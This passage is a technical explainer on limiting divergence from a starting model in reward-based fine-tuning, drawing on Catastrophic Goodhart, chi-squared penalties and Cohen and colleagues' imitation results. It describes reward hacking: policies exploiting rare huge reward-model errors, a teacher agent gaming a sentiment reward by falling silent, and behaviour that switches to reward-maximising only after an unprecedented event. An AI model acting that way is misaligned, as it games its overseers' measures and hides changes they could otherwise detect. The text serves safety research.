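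| Budget | Highest gain under a KL limit | Highest gain under a max-ratio limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 1.41 standard deviations | 1.02 |
| 4.6 nats | 3.03 | 2.67 |
| 10 nats | 4.47 | 4.14 |

At 4.6 nats, the quantilizer loses 12 percent of the gain but lowers the maximum probability of the one-in-a-million event from 38 percent to 0.01 percent. That looks like an excellent tradeoff for ordinary improvements in quality.

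A max-ratio limit is a much worse trade when the best answers are rare. Suppose π0 finds a correct proof once in a thousand tries. With a budget of 4.6 nats, a KL limit allows a success rate of about 75 percent, but a max-ratio limit allows only 10 percent. Both limits restrict rare good answers in the same way as rare bad ones. When a program can check the answers reliably, a developer has good reason to accept the weaker KL limit.

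The copyright experiments show a similar downside. He and colleagues measured factual accuracy as the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported, and copying as the longest run of words that matched the original book.

| Allowance per token | Budget over 200 tokens | Supported claims | Fluency, out of 5 | Longest copied run, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0 nats | 9% | 3.0 | 1.7 |
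| 0.1 nats | 20 nats | 10% | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 nats | 100 nats | 24% | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 1.0 nats | 200 nats | 43% | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 nats | 300 nats | 48% | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 5.0 nats | 1,000 nats | 53% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Risky model alone | No limit | 52% | 4.0 | 10.7 |

At 300 nats, the combined model copied hardly more than the safe model and kept most of the risky model's accuracy. It also solved 48.8 percent of a set of programming problems, compared with 50.6 percent for the risky model and 1.8 percent for the safe one. So a large budget can be enough to limit copying. But at 20 nats, still twice the budget in the earlier examples, the combined model lost almost all of the risky model's advantage in accuracy.

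Accuracy fell most for obscure subjects. As the allowance rose, it recovered quickly in biographies of well-known people and more slowly in those of little-known people. He and colleagues acknowledge that a large divergence can mean the risky model has learned an uncommon fact, not only that it has memorised a protected text.

A preference-trained model would probably lose less, because it starts from π0 and is usually much closer to it than a 70-billion-parameter model is to one with 1.8 billion. But running π0 alongside it would double the arithmetic for each token, because the two models are the same size. The small safe model added only 2.6 percent to the arithmetic and made generation about 1.1 times slower.

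Strong limits restrict improvement most when a model acts over many steps. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and one way this can happen is that the probability ratios multiply across steps. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, each of which π0 takes once in a thousand times. π0 would cause the disaster once in a billion attempts. A 1 percent quantilizer at each step could take each action 10 percent of the time, and so cause the disaster once in a thousand attempts. To keep the factor at 100 over a 20-step task, a developer could let each action become at most 1.26 times as likely as under π0, which leaves little room for improvement at any single step.

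## Does the guarantee survive a flawed reward and an imperfect starting model?

A divergence budget can fail even when a team measures total divergence perfectly. If the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence and no gain in true quality. If the starting checkpoint gives some probability to behaviour that the people it imitates would never show, training can make that behaviour common without exceeding the budget.

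### Rare, enormous reward errors

The ceiling on average reward, √(2σ² KL), holds only if the rewards of π0's responses have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when the tails are heavier. It treats the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed, in the paper's definition, if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are a familiar example.

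Their main theorem is that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under π0, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from π0 below ε. Limiting the KL divergence to any positive value therefore doesn't limit the average proxy reward.

The construction is simple. Pick a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of all responses scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. Keep their relative proportions, and scale everything else down to make room. These responses score at least t, so they add at least about c to the average. The cost in KL is roughly

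(c/t) × log(1/p)

where p is the probability that π0 scores above t. For a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls to zero as t rises.

Suppose π0 scores above t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Its average score is then 1.5. The table shows two policies that each raise that average by 15 points.

| | Threshold of 1,000 | Threshold of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exceeding it under π0 | 1 in 10^9 | 1 in 10^18 |
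| Chance under the new policy | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| KL divergence | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 11.5 nats | 18.4 nats |
| Max-ratio divergence | 16.1 nats | 29.9 nats |

The more extreme policy is closer to π0 in KL but further by the stricter measures. If π0's scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a policy would need a KL divergence from π0 of about 5,000 nats to score above 1,000 once in 100 responses.

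If true value is light-tailed, its average can barely change when the KL divergence is close to zero. The resulting model gets very high scores but is no better than π0. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The name is a little misleading, since in this case the model is no worse than π0 either. But by the same construction, if the harm done by π0's responses is heavy-tailed, a policy within any positive KL budget can do arbitrarily large harm on average.

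The theorem proves only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, reward and divergence will more likely grow together, which may leave room for true value to grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on KL, such as a divergence budget. In the toy model they use to argue this, a policy can improve its ordinary answers, exploit the reward model more often, or find exploits that produce larger reward errors. Larger errors add reward with little extra divergence. Once exploits supply most of the reward, the policy earns the most by letting its ordinary answers get worse and using the freed divergence to exploit more. The argument is plausible but informal, and they do not test it.

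A quantilizer avoids the unlimited reward. In the example, the best 1 percent of π0's responses average 7.0 points, a gain of 5.5, but the gain in true value may be small. Kwa and colleagues also consider selecting only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected responses falls back to π0's average as the threshold rises. This happens because very high scores then almost always come from huge errors, which are unrelated to quality.

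### When KL regularization does work

The conclusion reverses when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that true value then rises without limit as the penalty β approaches zero, provided that π0's responses have no maximum true value.

Suppose true value and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 under π0. At a divergence of 10 nats from π0, the policy with the highest proxy reward gains 3.2 points of true value and 3.2 points of error. Half the apparent improvement is error, but true value keeps rising as the allowed divergence increases.

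Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true value but varies only for mediocre responses, meaning those whose true value is within one standard deviation of the mean. As the threshold rises, nearly all the responses that pass it are mediocre ones with a large positive error. They suspect that some such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

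The evidence for light tails comes from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts that a Llama chat model wrote. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens could have been either light-tailed or heavy-tailed.

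Because sampling rarely reaches extreme rewards, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable under the Llama model that using it in 1 percent of responses would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. That is a very small gain for so much divergence, whereas the exploits in the theorem gain a lot of reward with little divergence.

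They acknowledge that a stronger search might find worse errors. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports that nonsense text can outscore GPT-5's answers at least 97 percent of the time on a reward model that ranked first on a standard benchmark. That is evidence of large errors, but whether the errors are heavy-tailed also depends on how rarely π0 would write such text. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) still describes common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. Strictly speaking, a reward model with a limited input length cannot have a heavy tail, because it has only finitely many inputs, so the practical concern is errors large enough to have a similar effect.

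The simplest defence is to bound the reward. If the team in the example clipped every score to between 0 and 10, a policy 0.15 nats from π0 would gain less than 3 points. But clipping can create a new error when the true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses if its reward were clipped.

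### Stricter divergences

Another defence is to limit a divergence that gives more weight to large probability ratios. Researchers have mostly studied chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π‖π0) = E[ π(y)/π0(y) ] − 1, with y drawn from π

The χ² divergence equals e^D₂ − 1, where D₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 2, so limiting either one also limits the other. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain in any reward is at most σ√χ², where σ is the reward's standard deviation under π0. This bound holds even if the reward has a heavy tail, as long as its variance under π0 is finite. In the example, σ is 0.87, so a budget of 4.6 nats on the order-2 divergence limits the gain to 8.6 points, whereas a KL budget would set no limit.

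Zhang and colleagues prove a ceiling on the gain for all Rényi orders above 1. They assume that the chance of a reward beyond t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scale, where θ = 2 corresponds to normal tails and tails with θ below 1 can be heavy. The ceiling then grows like the divergence to the power 1/θ. If θ is one half, doubling an already large divergence roughly quadruples the ceiling. The constants are large, and the ceiling stays above zero even when the two models are identical. The result therefore shows that the gain is finite, but the ceiling would be a poor guide to setting a budget.

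Chi-squared divergence also limits how much a reward model's error can grow as the policy moves away from π0. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on π0's responses is ε, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most ε√(1 + χ²), or ε × e^(D₂/2). When D₂ is 4.6 nats, this limit is about ten times ε. KL divergence gives no comparable limit. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) use this property of chi-squared divergence in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* to build a training method that changes one line of DPO. The method replaces the log of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its log, which penalises chi-squared and KL divergence together.

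The stricter penalty greatly lowers the largest ratio that training can produce when it solves the objective exactly. If rewards span a range R, the ratio is at most 1 + R/β, whereas with a KL penalty alone it can approach exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 11 and about 22,000, so the stricter penalty's limit is tight enough to be useful.

Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three seeds.

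| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The chi-squared method degrades much less under a weak penalty or long training, but when each method uses its best setting, the difference is within the noise. At the same β, the chi-squared model also stayed much closer to π0 in KL, so some of its advantage may come from moving less. The table does not compare the methods at equal divergence.

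Zhang and colleagues' experiments have a similar weakness, because they support the theory mostly under conditions the researchers created to test it. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with penalties based on Rényi orders from 1 (ordinary KL) to 10, all with a β of 1. Because the reward model looked light-tailed, they made the tail heavy by raising each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. With the KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With the higher orders, it rose and levelled off. The results followed the same pattern when they instead trained a model to attack an unmodified reward model.

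### A lower limit on true reward

All these ceilings concern how much reward a policy can gain. A developer would rather know that true reward has not fallen. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound of this kind, assuming that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r on π0's responses. If we measure each gain in standard deviations under π0, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

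Suppose r is 0.8 and χ² is 4, which is 1.6 nats of order-2 divergence. A proxy gain of 1.5 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.38, but with a proxy gain of 1 the bound is negative, so improvement isn't guaranteed. Such a rule would require more proxy gain for more divergence, so a team would reject a round that moved the model far for a small gain.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak in the worst case. They work out the least favourable true reward that has the assumed correlation and train the policy against it. The resulting bound is

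true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

In the example, it raises the guaranteed gain from 0.38 to 0.41. The improvement is larger when the policy gains as much proxy reward as its divergence allows. At a proxy gain of 2, the guarantee rises from 1.0 to 1.6.

Both bounds depend on r, which a team could estimate by having people rate a sample of π0's responses. Both concern the average, so they don't rule out rare disasters. As Liu and colleagues note, correlation on π0's responses also doesn't constrain the reward for responses that π0 never gives.

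In language-model training, the practical gain from using a chi-squared penalty instead of a KL penalty looks small so far. Laidlaw and colleagues measured true reward with a large reward model. The starting model scored 16.37, training with the best KL penalty reached 16.81, and training with the best chi-squared penalty reached 16.94. With no penalty, the score fell to 9.16. The difference between the two penalties' scores is smaller than the variation between KL runs, though the chi-squared runs were more consistent.

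### What an imitator cannot rule out

The starting model π0, which has so far served as the standard of trustworthy behaviour, is only trained to imitate people. Cohen and colleagues show that keeping a new policy close to an imitator does not guarantee that it stays close to the people. Training the imitator keeps the people's KL divergence from it small, but because KL divergence has no triangle inequality, this does not limit the new policy's divergence from the people.

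Their theorem concerns an idealised imitator, which treats every computer program as a possible explanation of how the people choose their actions. It first gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so simpler programs count for more, and then updates the weights as it observes their actions.

Now take any program that explains the data well, and add an instruction: after some event E that has never happened before, maximise the reward. Until E happens, the modified program makes exactly the same predictions as the original, so no amount of data can count against it. If the instruction adds Δ bits, the modified program keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. When E happens, the imitator must therefore give reward-maximising behaviour at least that much probability, even if the people would never behave that way. A policy trained against the imitator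 can then take up the behaviour at a cost of

KL(π‖imitator) < [ d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) ] / log 2

Here K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x, U is the reward, and E is the event. The last term combines v, the reward the policy must exceed, with ξ, the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far. The constant d covers the planning code.

The bound has no term for the amount of training data or the length of the agent's remaining lifetime. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A policy can also imitate people until such an event occurs, leaving its whole budget available for that moment.

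Limiting the max-ratio divergence, which is stricter than limiting the KL divergence, is only a partial defence. The proof shows that the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the new policy gives it, so neither divergence can exceed Δ bits. If Δ is 100 bits, a budget of 69 nats in either divergence permits the behaviour all the time. The choice of divergence matters a great deal for smaller budgets. Ten nats of KL divergence would allow the behaviour about 15 percent of the time, while ten nats of max-ratio divergence would allow it less than once in 10^25 times.

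An imitator of this kind would require infinite computation, so no real model is one. Cohen and colleagues defend the idealisation as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and argue that if it has a problem, better learning systems may have it too. The result also assumes that the agent can recognise and carry out a strategy for near-maximal reward, and it implies danger only if such strategies are harmful.

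### Silence within the budget

To see whether real models have a similar weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and also served as the agent's starting model. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

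They first tried a fixed penalty per token but could not find a setting that worked. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty stopped it from learning at all. They then built the limit into the policy network. At each token, the network sets how much of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixes the network's distribution with Mixtral's in the proportion that produces that much divergence. The program then subtracts the log-ratio of the chosen token from the budget. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats per episode and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward.

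The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty message from the teacher tends to produce an empty reply from the student, which the classifier scores as neutral, at 0.5. Short turns also leave room for more turns, and so for more rewards. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher fell almost completely silent and switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it used most of its budget trying to stay silent and only partly succeeded.

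GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts and judged the untrained Mixtral teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7 percent of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7 percent. It judged the 10-nat agent better than the 20-nat agent in 82.3 percent.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral while moving more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral imitates.

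Most of the divergence from staying silent comes from the first few empty messages. After those, Mixtral assigns high probability to more of them, so each further one has a log-ratio near zero. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the episode to 512 tokens and kept the total budget the same, the average divergence per token halved, but the teacher did not behave more normally. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch.

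For this reason, they advise practitioners to consider total divergence rather than the average per token. Suppose a full switch to some bad habit requires 8 nats of divergence. A limit of 0.02 nats per token prevents the switch over 256 tokens, where it allows 5.1 nats in total, but not over 512 tokens, where it allows 10.2. Laidlaw and colleagues found a related problem in a simulator of insulin dosing, where small changes in each dose led to very different blood glucose levels. Penalizing the average divergence of the doses produced no improvement over the starting policy, but penalizing divergence in the whole distribution of patient states and doses worked well.

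The teacher experiment tests only part of the theory. The agent learned a simple behaviour, silence, with little divergence from the starting model, as the proof would suggest. But the alarming step in the theorem is that a behaviour can be simple because it maximises reward, and silence is simple for other reasons. The reward was deliberately crude, and the starting model had not been fine-tuned on good teaching. Silence would probably require more divergence from a well-made supervised checkpoint, though the experiment can't show how much more.

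### What this means over several rounds

If the anchor is reset to the latest model after each round, a bad habit takes less divergence to strengthen each time. Suppose π0 shows some behaviour once in a million responses, and each round can diverge from the previous round's model by at most 1 nat. The first round can raise the behaviour to 9.5 percent of responses, the second can raise it to 68 percent, and the third can reach 100 percent using less than half a nat.

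Measuring from π0 counts the full divergence. The total would be 8.7 nats after round two and 13.8 nats after round three, so a team with a 10-nat limit would accept round two and reject round three. The limit prevents unlimited drift, but the divergence needed to make a behaviour common still depends on how likely it was under π0. More rounds also give training more chances to find behaviours that need little divergence.

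The divergence budget rarely prevents training from fixing π0's existing faults. Even eliminating a fault that appears in 99 percent of its responses takes only 4.6 nats. Teaching the model something good that π0 almost never does takes much more.

Retraining the reward model between rounds made later rounds safer in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. It helps with errors that the policy has begun to exploit often. Once a judge has seen a few silent teachers, the next reward model should give silence a low score. The heavy-tail construction is harder to catch this way, because its exploits can be too rare to appear in the judge's sample. And if a policy's behavior changes only after an unprecedented event, the judge will see nothing unusual before then.

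Huang and colleagues also describe a version of their method for many rounds. Every update has one penalty for leaving the current model and another, based on chi-squared and KL divergence, for leaving the original model π0. If preference scores lie between −1 and 1 and the updates are exact, no response ever becomes more than 1 + 1/β times as likely as under π0, up to a constant factor. This comes close to combining small steps with a firm limit on total divergence, but they support the many-round version only with proofs and ran experiments only on the one-round method.

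### An imitator that asks for help

Limiting divergence from π0 cannot correct flaws in π0. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a more cautious one that Cohen developed with other co-workers in 2022. It keeps a set of the most credible explanations of how people behave, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Those probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

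Suppose the chance that a person would send a certain email is 20, 10 or 0 percent, depending on which of three credible explanations is right. An ordinary imitator sends the email with a probability somewhere between 0 and 20 percent. The cautious imitator never sends it. It chooses not to send the email 80 percent of the time and asks for help the other 20 percent.

If the set contains the true description of the people, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. Any policy then diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the people, so a policy that stays within a given budget relative to the imitator also stays within it relative to the people. If that budget is finite, the policy will never do something the people would never do. The same reasoning applies to max-ratio divergence.

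One drawback is that the agent sometimes has to stop and ask. The chance of asking approaches zero over time, because the sum of its cubes is finite, but it may be high at first. A tight divergence budget could also rule out useful behaviour that no person has shown.

A larger obstacle is that no one can run the cautious imitator as defined. To guarantee with 99 percent probability that its set of credible explanations contains the truth, its credibility threshold must be below 1 percent of the weight the truth had before any data. If the truth takes 1,000 bits to describe, the threshold must be below 10^−303, and the set could contain an enormous number of explanations. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the imitator, but they are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, because all the models could share a blind spot.

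With an ordinary starting checkpoint, a team can at least check which known failures its divergence budget would allow. For a specific text, such as a run of empty replies, it can calculate the probability under π0 and, from that, how many nats of divergence the model would need to always produce that text. If that number is below the budget, the team needs a smaller budget, a better starting checkpoint or a separate safeguard.
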